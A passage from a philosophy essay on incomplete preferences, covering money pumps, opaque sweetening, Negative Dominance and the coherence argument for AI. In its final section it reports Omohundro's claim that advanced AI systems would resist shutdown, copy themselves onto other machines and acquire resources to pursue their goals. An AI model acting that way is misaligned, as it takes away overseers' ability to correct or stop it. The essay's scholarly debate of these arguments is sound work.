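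In Chang's pump, the agent may swap the egg for the album. After that, the policy rules out A−, because she has already turned down A, which she prefers to A−. She loses nothing by keeping the album, since she does not prefer A− to it.

The longer pump is more complicated, so we again start from the end. If the agent reaches the last offer, she has turned down B, so the policy rules out B− and she keeps the egg. When the dealer offers the album for nothing, she therefore chooses between B and A, and may take either. By the time he asks for two dollars, she has already refused A−, so the policy rules out A−−. Refusing to pay the first dollar can therefore lead only to the egg or the album, and neither is worse than A−.

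However, the policy doesn't rule out paying that first dollar, because the agent hasn't turned anything down yet. If she expects to take the album later, she is in effect choosing between A− and B, and she has a gap between those two. She could pay the dollar without breaking the policy or acting against any preference between them, and she would still have paid for an egg she could have kept.

She can close this loophole by choosing a plan before the dealer starts. She compares all the outcomes she could reach, picks one such that she prefers no other to it, and makes the choices that lead there. She prefers some other available outcome to each of A−, A−− and B−, so she plans for the egg or the album. The policy helps her keep to the plan because it rules out the soured options she might otherwise switch to.

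Peter Hammond published another variant in 1988, in which the agent first chooses between two menus, one containing A− and B and the other A and B−. Precaution doesn't help her here, since on either menu she could end up with a soured version of something on the other. She can avoid this by planning ahead, choosing the first menu in order to take the album or the second in order to take the egg. Thornley's policy gives the same result if we count everything on the rejected menu as turned down.

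### Whether the policy goes against her preferences

A policy that protected the agent by making her choose things she liked less would not be much of a defence. Thornley has a short proof that his never does this. It assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows all the offers in advance, and that she can use backward induction. It goes as follows:

1. Suppose that the agent has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z, and that the policy makes her act against a preference.
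2. Then it must rule out one option, say Y, because she prefers X to Y, and leave her with Z although she prefers Y to Z.
3. Since her strict preferences are transitive, she also prefers X to Z.
4. She therefore prefers X to everything she can now get. But she knew what was coming, so she would have taken X when she had the chance. The situation described in the first step cannot arise.

The proof is valid, and each assumption is necessary. Without transitivity, she might prefer X to Y and Y to Z but have a gap between X and Z. She might then reasonably give up X, expecting the policy to lead her to Z, and the policy would require her to take Z even though she prefers Y. A defender of gaps can't use Gustafsson's pump to establish transitivity, because that pump assumes completeness.

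An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid loss by planning ahead. If her strict preferences do not run in a circle, any finite set of outcomes contains at least one to which she prefers no other. If she heads for that outcome, she won't prefer anything she passes on the way or could switch to later, so she never acts against a preference or ends up with something worse than she could have had. This reasoning doesn't require full transitivity, and it covers decision trees of any finite size. Sami Petersen has since proved more general theorems about choice rules of this kind.

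Foresight is the other assumption that could fail. Suppose that a thief steals the album just after the swap, and the dealer, out of pity, offers the agent A− for nothing. Read literally, the policy forbids her either to take it or to go home with nothing, because both are worse than A, which she turned down. She should take A−, so a usable version of the policy needs an exception for cases in which everything left is worse than something she refused. The exception must also cover cases in which she turned down a sure thing for a gamble and lost. Neither case helps the defender of completeness, because a loss from bad luck or ignorance doesn't show that anything is wrong with the agent's preferences.

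The policy can't protect an agent with circular preferences from loss. Suppose she has A, and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A dealer offers to leave for a small payment. If she refuses, he offers B for A, and if she refuses that, C for A. To keep A without paying, she would have to refuse C at the end even though she prefers it. Gustafsson's argument against her doesn't need precaution, because her preferences settle what she does at every step. Incomplete preferences leave several of the steps open, and a policy can settle those without overriding any preference.

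### Whether past options may count

Gustafsson objects that options the agent has already passed up should make no difference to her choice. Once she holds the album, the original egg is a sunk cost. She only has to choose between the album and A−, and she has no preference between them.

His book discusses what he calls the Conservative Approach, a strategy very close to Thornley's that Wlodek Rabinowicz described in 1995. An agent who has adopted a plan follows it as long as she does not prefer to depart from it. He grants that this never makes her choose against her preferences, and that it would block his pump for completeness if rationality required it. But he doesn't see what would be irrational about departing from the plan. Suppose the agent had planned to keep the egg and has reached the last offer, where she can have A or B−. Presumably, her only reason for not planning on B− was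 that B was available and better. B is no longer available, so that reason no longer applies.

The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that Gustafsson's agents seem to have no memory. The objection is to the standard pump for circular preferences, in which the agent treats each choice as her last. In the longer pump for gaps, the agent looks ahead through the whole tree and may remember every offer she has refused. The assumption at issue here is separability, which implies only that these memories can't make an otherwise acceptable choice irrational.

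The comparison with sunk costs seems to me a weak objection to following the policy. People commit the sunk-cost fallacy when what they have already spent leads them to pass up something they would now prefer. The agent who keeps the album passes up nothing she prefers. She has to choose somehow, and remembering the egg is at least as good a way as tossing a coin.

 

That shows only that she may follow the policy, which Gustafsson can accept. His argument also depends on the claim that she may depart from it. If she may, B− remains a possible result of refusing the album, and precaution still applies.

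The obvious response is that she knows she won't depart from it. If she is certain that she will keep the egg at the last offer, refusing the album carries no danger. Gustafsson replies that his derivation of precaution makes no assumption about what the agent believes, so it holds even if she is certain. This is correct, but it has the odd consequence that someone acts irrationally if she swaps the egg for the album knowing that she will refuse A−, and then refuses it. It is hard to say what her mistake was, since she prefers nothing on offer to the album she ends up with and never ran any risk that she knew of.

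Precaution also fits ties better than gaps. Suppose each dollar counts for one point of money for the agent with a money-leaning and a love-leaning utility function. The album has utilities of 4 and 6 on the two functions respectively, the egg 6 and 4, and the album less a dollar 3.4 and 5.6. If she is unsure what she would do at the last offer, but thinks the chance that she would keep the egg is above about 23 per cent, refusing the album has a higher expected utility on the money-leaning function and a lower one on the love-leaning function. She therefore has a gap between taking the album and refusing it, but precaution requires her to take it. If she had been indifferent between the egg and the album, any chance of ending up with the album less a dollar would have given her a reason to take the album at once.

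Someone who rejects precaution has to reject at least one of the principles behind it. If Thornley's policy is a requirement, it conflicts with separability, because it makes taking A− irrational because of an egg that is no longer available. The policy is compatible with separability if it is only a sensible habit, but then an agent who lapses and loses a dollar has made no irrational choice. Her defender must say either that the sequence was irrational although no step in it was, which contradicts rational decomposition, or that losing the dollar was not irrational.

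Rabinowicz offers a counterexample to rational decomposition. Suppose the agent is undecided between two complete rankings, one with the album above both versions of the egg and one with it below both. The first ranking supports swapping the egg for the album, and the second supports swapping the album for A−, but neither supports doing both. Gustafsson answers that a requirement on whole sequences, with no requirement on any single choice, could never guide the agent away from the loss when she has to choose. Thornley's policy does guide her then. But if that guidance is binding, separability fails and rational decomposition survives.

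The dispute is therefore mainly about rules for choosing over time. If two agents with the same gaps in their preferences face the same dealer, the one who follows precaution will pay a dollar, while the one who follows a plan will keep her egg. The money pump counts against incomplete preferences only if it is irrational for an agent to let her plans or past refusals settle what her preferences leave open, and the case for calling that irrational is no stronger than the case for separability.

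Completeness has one practical advantage here. An agent whose preferences are complete and transitive can forget every offer she has refused and still be safe from these pumps, but an agent with incomplete preferences needs to keep a record of past offers. Suppose a museum has no preference between the egg and the album. One curator may swap the egg for the album, and her successor, who doesn't know the museum had the egg, may swap the album for A−. The museum has then lost a dollar, although neither curator acted against its preferences.

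## Incomplete preferences when outcomes are uncertain

In the money pumps, the agent knew what each choice would get her. More recently, philosophers have studied choices whose results depend on chance, and have found that an agent with gaps in her preferences must give up at least one of several attractive principles about risk. Some take this as an argument for completeness, because an agent without gaps can usually keep all the principles.

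### Sweetening a closed box

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets the Fabergé egg and which gets the wedding album, then adds a dollar to one of the boxes. The agent may keep one box. She knows how the boxes were filled but not how the coin landed.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetened box | Egg plus a dollar (A+) | Album plus a dollar (B+) |
| Plain box | Album (B) | Egg (A) |

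She would like the extra dollar, but she has a preferential gap between the egg and the album, with or without the dollar added to either. The case comes from Hare's *Take the sugar*, and philosophers call it opaque sweetening.

The argument for the sweetened box is that both boxes give her an even chance of the egg or the album, and only one has a dollar in it. But there is also an argument that she may take either box. If the coin landed heads, she is choosing between the egg plus a dollar and the album, and has no preference. If it landed tails, she is choosing between the album plus a dollar and the egg, and again has no preference. So she already knows that she would not prefer the sweetened box if she could see inside. Hare set out arguments on both sides and favoured taking the dollar.

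The argument for the sweetened box relies on a principle called Stochastic Dominance. Take two lotteries and divide each into equally likely parts. If we can pair the parts so that one lottery's prize is always at least as preferred as its partner, and sometimes preferred, then the agent must prefer that lottery. Here we pair the egg plus a dollar with the egg, and the album plus a dollar with the album, even though the paired prizes go with different sides of the coin. (The usual definition instead compares the chances of getting something at least as good as each outcome. Jeffrey Russell has shown that, when there are gaps, it can favour a lottery whose worst prize is worse than anything in the other.)

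The rival principle, Statewise Maximality, allows the agent not to prefer a lottery if, however the coin lands, she would not prefer its prize to the other lottery's prize. Miriam Schoenfield and Ryan Doody have defended versions of it, as have Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield. Schoenfield objects that a theory requiring the agent to take the sweetened box goes beyond anything the agent cares about, since the agent is certain that this box won't get her a prize she prefers to the one in the other box.

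### The case for Stochastic Dominance

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reply to two arguments for Statewise Maximality. One appeals to deference: if the agent knows she would have no preference once fully informed, she may have none now. But she shouldn't always adopt the attitudes she expects to have later. Suppose one ticket gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. She knows she won't be indifferent between the tickets after the toss, yet she should be indifferent before it. Anyone who appeals to deference has to explain why the agent may adopt a future lack of preference but not a future lack of indifference.

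The other argument, Schoenfield's, is that only final outcomes matter. Francis and Gustafsson agree that final outcomes matter, but they object to treating a state as neutral whenever the agent has no preference between its two prizes. If such states were neutral, she should prefer any lottery that gives her a preferred prize in one state and never a dispreferred one. Suppose that, across three equally likely states, a red ticket pays A+, B and A respectively, a green ticket pays A, A+ and B, and a blue ticket pays B, A and A+. She would then have to prefer red to green, green to blue, and blue to red, although all three tickets offer the same prizes with the same chances. Doody avoids the cycle by rejecting this stronger rule while still permitting her to take either box. He then needs another explanation of why only final outcomes matter.

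Francis and Gustafsson suggest adding up the considerations that favour each outcome. The sentimental reasons for the plain box if the coin lands heads are exactly as strong as those for the sweetened box if it lands tails, so they cancel out. The financial reasons favour the sweetened box by a dollar.

They also argue directly that the agent should not care which side of the coin gives her the egg and which gives her the album. Consider four tickets that pay out in three equally likely states:

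| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 | Egg | Album | Nothing |
| Ticket 2 | Nothing | Album | Egg |
| Ticket 3 | Album | Nothing | Egg |
| Ticket 4 | Album | Egg | Nothing |

1. Given two equally likely states, she does not care which of them gives her the egg and which gives her nothing. The same goes for the album and nothing. These comparisons involve no hard choices, because both the egg and the album are at least as good as nothing in every respect.
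2. Each ticket differs from the next by one swap of this kind. The Sure-Thing Principle lets her ignore any state in which two lotteries give the same prize, so she is indifferent between each ticket and the next.
3. If her indifference is transitive, she is indifferent between tickets 1 and 4.
4. Those two tickets both pay nothing in state 3. Ignoring that state, she is indifferent between getting the egg in state 1 and the album in state 2, and getting them the other way round.

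She should therefore be indifferent to swapping the plain box's two possible prizes. After the swap, the sweetened box contains the same item as the plain box plus a dollar, however the coin lands, so she must prefer the sweetened box.

Keeping Statewise Maximality would require rejecting transitivity, the Sure-Thing Principle or the easy comparisons in step 1. Rejecting the easy comparisons would mean giving up almost all reasoning from chances. Some philosophers and economists already reject the Sure-Thing Principle because they think it can be rational to pay extra for certainty, as people do in an example by the economist Maurice Allais. But the leading theories that reject the principle still treat lotteries with the same prizes and chances alike, so they too imply indifference between tickets 1 and 4.

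Statewise Maximality is also hard to build into a general theory. The best-developed attempt, which Hare described and then rejected, lets the agent weigh the things she cares about differently in each state. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Harvey Lederman (2024) points out that this would allow a collector who values every matchstick equally to refuse an even chance of winning a hundred matchsticks or losing one. She could give matchsticks almost no weight in the state where she wins and almost full weight in the state where she loses.

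A defender of gaps can accept Stochastic Dominance. Suppose the sweetening adds one point of money for the agent with a money-leaning and a love-leaning utility function. The sweetened box then has an expected utility of 5.6 on the money-leaning function and 5.4 on the love-leaning one, while the plain box has 5 on both. So she takes the sweetened box and still has gaps in her preferences. Opaque sweetening is a problem only for those who want both gaps and Statewise Maximality.

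### A coin toss between prizes she doesn't prefer

An agent with a money-leaning and a love-leaning utility function may prefer a coin toss between the egg and the album to her grandmother's ring, although she prefers neither the egg nor the album to the ring. The ring is a compromise that scores 4.9 on both love and money.

| Option | Money-leaning utility | Love-leaning utility |
|---|---|---|
| Egg (A) | 6 | 4 |
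| Album (B) | 4 | 6 |
| Ring (C) | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Even chance of egg or album | 5 | 5 |

Her preference for the toss violates Negative Dominance, which Lederman (2023) introduced in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. Under this principle, an agent prefers one lottery to another only if she prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. It is weaker than Statewise Maximality because it ignores which state each prize comes in. With the closed boxes, for example, it allows the agent to prefer the sweetened box to the plain one, since she prefers A+ in the first to A in the second. Her preference for the toss violates it because she prefers neither the egg nor the album to the ring.

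The principle is attractive because she will take home either the egg or the album, not an average of the two, and she prefers neither to the ring. Suppose she can't decide when we offer her all three, and we then let her choose between the ring and a coin toss for the other two instead. It would be strange if the choice were now easy, unless she enjoys tossing coins or is glad to avoid a decision. Nobody with complete preferences has this problem, because any plausible theory of complete preferences satisfies Negative Dominance.

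Lederman shows that the trouble doesn't come from representing her preferences by a set of utility functions. His example is Mira, who has five marbles and five matchsticks. She values each extra marble equally, and each extra matchstick equally, and neither likes nor dislikes risk. So if only marbles or only matchsticks are at stake, she is indifferent between a gamble and its average result, a condition Lederman calls Unidimensional Expectations. She has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, or between keeping what she has and trading two matchsticks for four marbles. Mira's preferences have wider gaps than those of the agent with the love and money scores, who would accept either trade if it were in points of love and money.

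We now offer her two versions of a roll of a fair four-sided die:

| Die | Basic roll | Improved roll |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Win 4 matchsticks | Win 4 matchsticks |
| 2 | Lose 4 matchsticks | Lose 4 matchsticks, win 4 marbles |
| 3 | Win 4 marbles | Win 4 marbles |
| 4 | Lose 4 marbles | Lose 4 marbles, win 4 matchsticks |

1. The basic roll combines a fair bet in matchsticks with a fair bet in marbles. Mira is indifferent between each bet and keeping what she has. Independence therefore makes her indifferent between the basic roll and keeping what she has.
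2. The improved roll adds something she wants to two of the results and takes nothing away, so she prefers it to keeping what she has.
3. In the improved roll, a 2 or a 3 wins her four marbles and costs her either four matchsticks or none. She is indifferent between an even chance of these two results and winning four marbles for two matchsticks.
4. A 1 or a 4 wins her four matchsticks and costs her either no marbles or four. She is indifferent between an even chance of these two results and winning four matchsticks for two marbles.
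5. By Independence, she is indifferent between the improved roll and a coin toss between the two trades. So she must prefer the coin toss to keeping what she has.

But she doesn't prefer either trade to keeping what she has. She can't satisfy all of Negative Dominance, Independence and Unidimensional Expectations.

The proof needs a rich enough set of options, but these are not especially unusual. Lederman also gets the same conflict from weaker assumptions, which allow Mira to dislike risk or to care less about each extra marble.

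Independence and Negative Dominance are compatible if we assume nothing about gambles in a single good. However, Lederman's proof of this uses an agent whose set of utility functions includes every function that never falls when she gets more of both goods, so she would have very few preferences about risk. She wouldn't even prefer a 99 per cent chance of a hundred matchsticks to one matchstick for certain, because some function in her set gives the ninety-nine extra matchsticks no value.

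The conflict also disappears if the gaps in her preferences are suitably one-sided, for example if she cannot rank some trades of marbles for matchsticks but can rank every trade of matchsticks for marbles. It is hard to see why a rational person's gaps would have to be like this.

### Giving up Negative Dominance or Independence

A defender of gaps can reject Negative Dominance and keep Independence, as multi-utility theories do. Francis and Gustafsson support this choice with an example about a job offer. The applicant can take a salary of $160,000 with 35 days of vacation, or a mystery package that is equally likely to be $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The mystery package averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is worse than the known package in both respects. If the applicant values money and vacation linearly, it seems reasonable to prefer the known package, even if she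 doesn't prefer it to either possible result of the mystery package.

Each side says the other's view requires agents to have a fetish. Francis and Gustafsson say that Negative Dominance requires an agent to care about whether one outcome is preferred overall, beyond caring about the money and vacation that make it preferred. Lederman says that rejecting the principle requires Mira to care about features of a whole gamble, beyond caring about its prizes. They disagree about whether more money in one state can make up for less money in another when the amount of vacation changes in the opposite direction in each state. Lederman doubts that it always can, because averages leave out how the goods are combined. A coin toss between winning four of both goods and losing two of both has the same average as the toss between Mira's two trades, but with the trades she has to give something up however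 the coin lands.

There is a good explanation of why the agent with the love and money scores should prefer the toss to the ring. Whichever single weighting of love and money she settled on, the egg or the album would beat the ring. She doesn't know which, but she knows that the toss has a higher expected utility than the ring on every weighting. Lederman considers a similar explanation and finds that it suits people who think hard choices are vague, since they believe that one option is better although it is indeterminate which. It is less convincing for people who think the options are incomparable, because they deny that any weighting is correct, even an indeterminate one.

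Isaac Levi's theory of choice would also make the preference less surprising. On his view, an agent may choose an option only if it is best on at least one of her weightings. When the egg, the album and the ring are all available, the ring is not best on any of them, so she cannot permissibly choose it. It is then no longer odd that she must prefer a toss between the egg and the album to the ring. She may still choose the ring, though, if the only alternative is the egg, or if the only alternative is the album. Lederman finds it implausible that having both alternatives would make the ring impermissible.

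The other option is to keep Negative Dominance and give up Independence. Lederman has worked out a theory that does this by combining Negative Dominance and Stochastic Dominance with a rule he calls Good Expectations. Under this rule, if the agent can rank all of a lottery's possible prizes against each other, she is indifferent between the lottery and its average result. Mira can rank winning four of both goods against losing two of both, so she values a coin toss between them as much as winning one marble and one matchstick. She can't rank the two trades against each other, so the rule doesn't apply to a toss between them, and she need not prefer the toss to what she has. An agent following this theory would still take the sweetened box but would have no preference between the ring and the toss for the egg or the album.

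Lederman proved that the three principles are consistent for an agent who prefers one outcome to another only if it is at least as good in both respects. Such an agent is more extreme than Mira, since they won't give up a single marble for any number of matchsticks. The theory also has strange consequences, such as that Mira is indifferent between keeping what she has and taking either of the two fair bets, but not between keeping what she has and taking the basic die roll, although the roll only combines the bets. Mira doesn't dislike risk, so this can't be explained by the usual reason for rejecting Independence, which is that a sure thing has a special value for someone who dislikes risk. Lederman leaves open whether a better theory could avoid this result, and he has not found a simple formula for the preferences his theory allows.

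Gustafsson's money pump for Independence assumes completeness, so it can't be used against this theory. But the theory still doesn't explain why rational agents with gaps would violate Independence in just this way. Rejecting Negative Dominance looks better for most defenders of gaps, because multi-utility representations already give them a well-developed theory and they have at least a partial explanation of the surprising preference.

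### Two people and two possible lives

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, use Negative Dominance to argue that no two lives or outcomes are incomparable in value. Let a be a life as an artist and b a life as a banker, and suppose that neither is better for the person who lives it, but that they are not equally good either. Let a+ be the artist's life with a slightly higher income. A coin toss will affect two people, Patricia and Omar.

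| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Split lottery | Patricia gets a, Omar gets b | Patricia gets b, Omar gets a |
| Shared lottery | Patricia gets a+, Omar gets a | Both get b |

The shared lottery improves Patricia's prospects, since she has an even chance of a+ or b instead of a or b. Omar's prospects are the same in both lotteries. The shared lottery is therefore better by a weak version of the Pareto criterion that Tarsney and colleagues call Personal Good. This principle applies only if each person has the same chance of existing in both lotteries. Under it, a person's prospects are better in one lottery only when they stochastically dominate that person's prospects in the other, so it requires few assumptions about how to weigh risks.

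But if lives a and b are incomparable, it seems that neither possible outcome of the shared lottery is better than either possible outcome of the split lottery. By Negative Dominance, applied here to value instead of preference, the shared lottery is not better. To reach this contradiction, Tarsney and colleagues need three further assumptions:

- Richness: lotteries like these exist and fall within the ranking.
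- Incomparability Transmission: if two outcomes differ only in that one person has life a in one and life b in the other, and those lives are incomparable, then the outcomes are incomparable too.
- Small Improvements: if an outcome is incomparable with two others, we can make it slightly better or slightly worse for someone without making it comparable with either.

Richness is hard to deny, since the argument needs only two ordinary coin tosses. Someone might reject Incomparability Transmission on the grounds that an outcome's value depends on how lives are distributed. If variety is good, the split lottery has better outcomes, but this only strengthens the case that the shared lottery is not better. If equality is good, the shared lottery may have better outcomes. Tarsney and colleagues reply that we can then improve a life in the split lottery instead. Personal Good would then imply that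 the split lottery is better, which Negative Dominance would still rule out.

The rule that one outcome is better than another if it is better for someone and not worse for anyone leads to cycles. If the three states on the red, green and blue tickets were three people, the rule would make red better than green, green better than blue, and blue better than red. This is a problem for a critic of Small Improvements, who might use the rule to argue that it is better for Patricia to get a+ and Omar a than for her to get a and him b.

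Personal Good is more controversial. Suppose one coin toss gives two people equally good lives however it lands, while another gives each of them slightly better prospects but always leaves one worse off than the other. An egalitarian may prefer the first. Others may doubt that better prospects are in themselves good for a person, since she lives only one of the lives she might have had. Tarsney and colleagues mention that the philosopher Ralf Bader would give up Personal Good, but they see no connection between these objections and incomparability.

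Tarsney and colleagues think it more natural for a defender of incomparability to give up Negative Dominance. She can replace it with a weaker principle: one lottery is better than another only if, on every complete ranking that fits the facts about value, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. On rankings that place a at least as high as b, a+ for Patricia and a for Omar is better than either split outcome. On rankings that place b higher, b for both is better. So the shared lottery can be better even though we can't say which of its outcomes makes it better. Tarsney and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that the weaker principle avoids all their conflicts in cases with finitely many outcomes.

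Completeness does not always save both principles either. Tarsney and colleagues describe two lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes and no limit on the size of the population. In the first, everyone who might exist has a two-thirds chance of a good life if they exist, and in the second only a one-third chance. Yet total welfare is certain to be −1 in the first lottery and +1 in the second. Personal Good implies that the first lottery is better, but if total welfare determines how good an outcome is, Negative Dominance implies that it is not. At least one of the principles therefore has exceptions even when the ranking of outcomes is complete, which weakens the argument for accepting completeness to keep both.

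If b stands for never existing, the argument also counts against theories of population ethics on which adding a person with a barely good life makes an outcome neither better nor worse nor equally good. All these conclusions are about value, so even if they are correct, they don't show that a person must have a preference between the egg and the album.

Lederman thinks that rationality requires complete preferences only if value is complete. Suppose Mira knows that neither of two options is better for her, that they are not equally good, and that nothing else is at stake. It is unclear what reason we could give her to form a preference anyway. Lederman regards his own puzzle as only weak evidence that value is complete. The value of a gamble may behave differently from the value of its prizes. Similarly, we can rank piles of one-dollar bills by counting them, even if there is no fact about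 which of two casino bets is worth more.

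## What incompleteness shows about the coherence argument for AI

Even if rationality permits gaps in preference, capable AI systems may turn out not to have any. The best-known reason for expecting this is the coherence argument, which has three steps:

1. Certain theorems show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. A dominated strategy is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about, and better in none.
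2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI agents will act as if they were maximising expected utility.

Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, argued that systems able to improve themselves would converge on a design derived from von Neumann's work in economics. He expected such systems to have drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Omohundro (2008) warned that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to copy itself onto other machines, unless its designers were very careful. It would do this without being programmed to, because these behaviours would help it pursue its goal.

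Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, developed the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay on the website Arbital. He asks why an AI should care about expected utility just because it appears in all the textbooks. He answers that many different theorems point to it and no rival theory has comparable support.

### What the theorems prove

In 2023 Thornley objected that the first step is false, because none of the theorems that writers on AI had cited supports it. The table summarises his survey.

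| Result | What it establishes | Why it does not support the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | An agent's preferences fit some utility function if and only if they satisfy the four axioms | It is not about dominated strategies |
| Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Similar results; Savage also derives the agent's probabilities from her preferences | They are not about dominated strategies |
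| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief violate the rules of probability will accept bets that are certain to lose money overall | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It is only about beliefs |
| Complete Class Theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

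The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies that no utility function fits the preferences of the agent with the egg and the album, but not that she will lose a dollar. A defender of the first step can add a money pump, but one for completeness needs its own premises, such as the claim that options already refused should not affect later choices. One commenter replied that theorems have assumptions too. Thornley answered that a theorem has the form "if the axioms hold, a utility function exists", which is true whether or not the axioms hold. The conclusion of a money-pump argument is true only if its premises are.

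The Complete Class Theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, is more relevant because it is about dominated strategies. Suppose an agent is going out and doesn't know whether it will rain. The table gives the utility of each result.

| Policy | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take an umbrella | 8 | 4 |
| Take nothing | 2 | 9 |
| Take a newspaper | 4 | 5 |

The newspaper is better than the umbrella in dry weather and better than nothing in the rain, so neither alternative dominates it. But a coin toss between the umbrella and nothing has an expected utility of 5 if it rains and 6.5 if it stays dry, which is better than the newspaper in both cases. The newspaper is also not the best choice at any probability of rain, because it beats the umbrella only if the chance of rain is below 20 per cent and beats taking nothing only if the chance is above two thirds.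 By the theorem, a policy in a simple case like this one is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some positive probabilities of rain and dry weather.

The argument assumes completeness before it applies the theorem, because the table already has a number in every cell. Suppose instead that one policy gives the agent the album if it rains and the egg if it stays dry, and another does the reverse. If she has a gap between the egg and the album, no single set of numbers captures how she compares these results. The theorem supplies the probabilities but assumes the utilities. Thornley accepts that an agent with complete and transitive preferences who avoids dominated strategies must act as an expected utility maximiser. That version of the first step is a theorem, but it can't show that an agent will have complete preferences, because it assumes them.

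Omohundro tried to derive the axioms from the absence of vulnerabilities. According to Thornley, he overlooked completeness and therefore assumed that an agent without circular preferences ranks everything. The agent with the egg and the album is a counterexample, because her preferences aren't circular but don't form a single ranking.

### Whether completeness is boilerplate

One could reply that completeness is a technical convenience, and that a slightly weaker theorem would support the coherence argument just as well. Wentworth (2018) argued in *Don't Get Distracted by the Boilerplate* that people often dismiss a theorem because of an unrealistic "boilerplate" assumption that only serves to make the main idea precise.

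His first example is a theorem about functions that give the same result whatever the order of their inputs. If such a function is continuous and increases with each input, we can transform it into addition, just as logarithms transform multiplication into addition. If it doesn't always increase, we can still write it in terms of the addition of vectors, so the main idea holds.

Wentworth applies this to the complaint that nobody has preferences over every possible state of the universe. He replies, "Completeness is really just there to keep the math clean." He argues that if an agent has no utility function over some small neighbourhood of states, someone can exploit it using only those states. He adds that real-world agents often can't just ignore an offer. He does not think every objection to the theorem makes this mistake.

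His reply deals well with states that an agent has never thought about, because we can restrict the theorem to the options she has considered, but it doesn't deal with a gap between familiar options. Even if we consider only the egg, the egg plus a dollar and the album, no utility function fits the agent's preferences, so Wentworth's claim implies that someone should be able to exploit her using those three options. A dealer could try Chang's money pump, but the agent can avoid the loss by planning ahead. Wentworth's claim is much more plausible for circular preferences, because an agent who has them can't protect herself by planning unless she overrides one of them.

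One commenter on Wentworth's post replied that the dispute is about whether the weaker theorem keeps the main idea. He asked for three concrete examples of real losses and challenged anyone to show how to exploit an agent who violates completeness. Another commenter couldn't see how an agent could violate it, since any agent must either prefer one of two options or have no preference between them. This is in effect Savage's reading.

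The first commenter gave two examples. In one, an agent has no preference until she has to choose, then tosses a coin and sticks with the result. In the other, a person doesn't have time to fully evaluate two complicated options and relies on whatever information comes to hand. He also cited Aumann's 1962 paper and the later theorem of Dubra and colleagues. The citations are better evidence than the examples, because the coin-tosser has a complete ranking once the coin lands, and the hurried person might form one if she had more time. Aumann doubted that rationality requires an exact break-even point even in simple cases.

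A third commenter first thought that money pumps justified completeness as well as transitivity. He then noticed that he had defined indifference as the absence of strict preference. Under that definition, a gap in preferences counts as a failure of indifference to be transitive, and he doubted that any money pump could rule that out. But he was happy with Aumann's theory and thought that losing a unique utility function mattered little. He concluded that Aumann's work was an example of Wentworth's point, not a counterexample.

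He is right that completeness is boilerplate if we only want a function that never gives an option a lower number than something the agent likes less. But the coherence argument is supposed to tell us how AI agents will behave, and for that purpose completeness is not boilerplate. Two functions that fit her incomplete preferences equally well can give opposite predictions about whether she will choose the album or the egg plus a dollar.

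### The exchange of 2023

When Thornley published his objection, one commenter responded with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every swap between possible worlds, which is negative if someone would have to pay the agent to make the swap, and suppose nobody can make money by taking the agent on a round trip. Then if the agent would pay to go from world 1 to world 2 and from world 2 to world 3, it must demand payment to go from world 3 back to world 1. Otherwise the three prices would add up to more than zero, and the round trip would be a money pump. The commenter acknowledged that giving the agent a price for every swap assumes completeness.

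Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but pointed out that it only rules out circular preferences. An agent can satisfy its conditions and still have no utility function. Suppose it demands five dollars to swap the egg for the album and five dollars to swap the album for the egg. Nobody can profit by trading it from one to the other and back. But if it were maximising a utility function, and five dollars made little difference to how much it valued money, it could not demand five dollars in both directions, because at least one of the swaps would leave it no worse off even without payment. Wentworth mentions that a model of betting can include such differences between buying and selling prices and keep most of its structure. The structure that remains is close to Bewley's theory, in which an agent with a gap in its preferences keeps what it has.

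Another commenter tried to complete the argument for Thornley. Whenever an agent couldn't compare two goods, the commenter would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, and the agent wouldn't object because it had no preference. But an agent that plans ahead has a reason to object to the last swap.

Not every critic defended completeness. One thought that arguing against the axiom was worthwhile and had a long history in the theory of rational agents. He found Thornley's arguments a decent contribution, though not very impressive. He objected that Thornley had gone too far in accusing everyone who had ever referred to coherence theorems of making a mistake. Thornley replied that people could use the term "coherence theorem" however they liked. But he said it would still be a mistake to claim that there are theorems implying that any agent that isn't an expected utility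 maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies, or to cite the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem or the others in his survey as examples.

Part of this dispute is about the term "coherence theorem". Several critics preferred a broader definition that covers any proof that an agent who follows certain principles will have a certain property, and there are plenty of such proofs. One critic compared Thornley to someone who denies that there are impossibility theorems about voting because the assumptions of Kenneth Arrow's theorem don't always hold. This is a fair objection to his use of the term, but it doesn't fix the first step of the argument. Someone who used Arrow's theorem to draw a conclusion about a real election would also have to show that its assumptions held there.

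The commenter with the theorem about prices made a better point, that a description in plain English can't list every condition of a theorem. Leaving out an undisputed condition is harmless. But the condition omitted here was completeness, which Aumann had called perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, and people were using the theorem to predict that machines would satisfy it.

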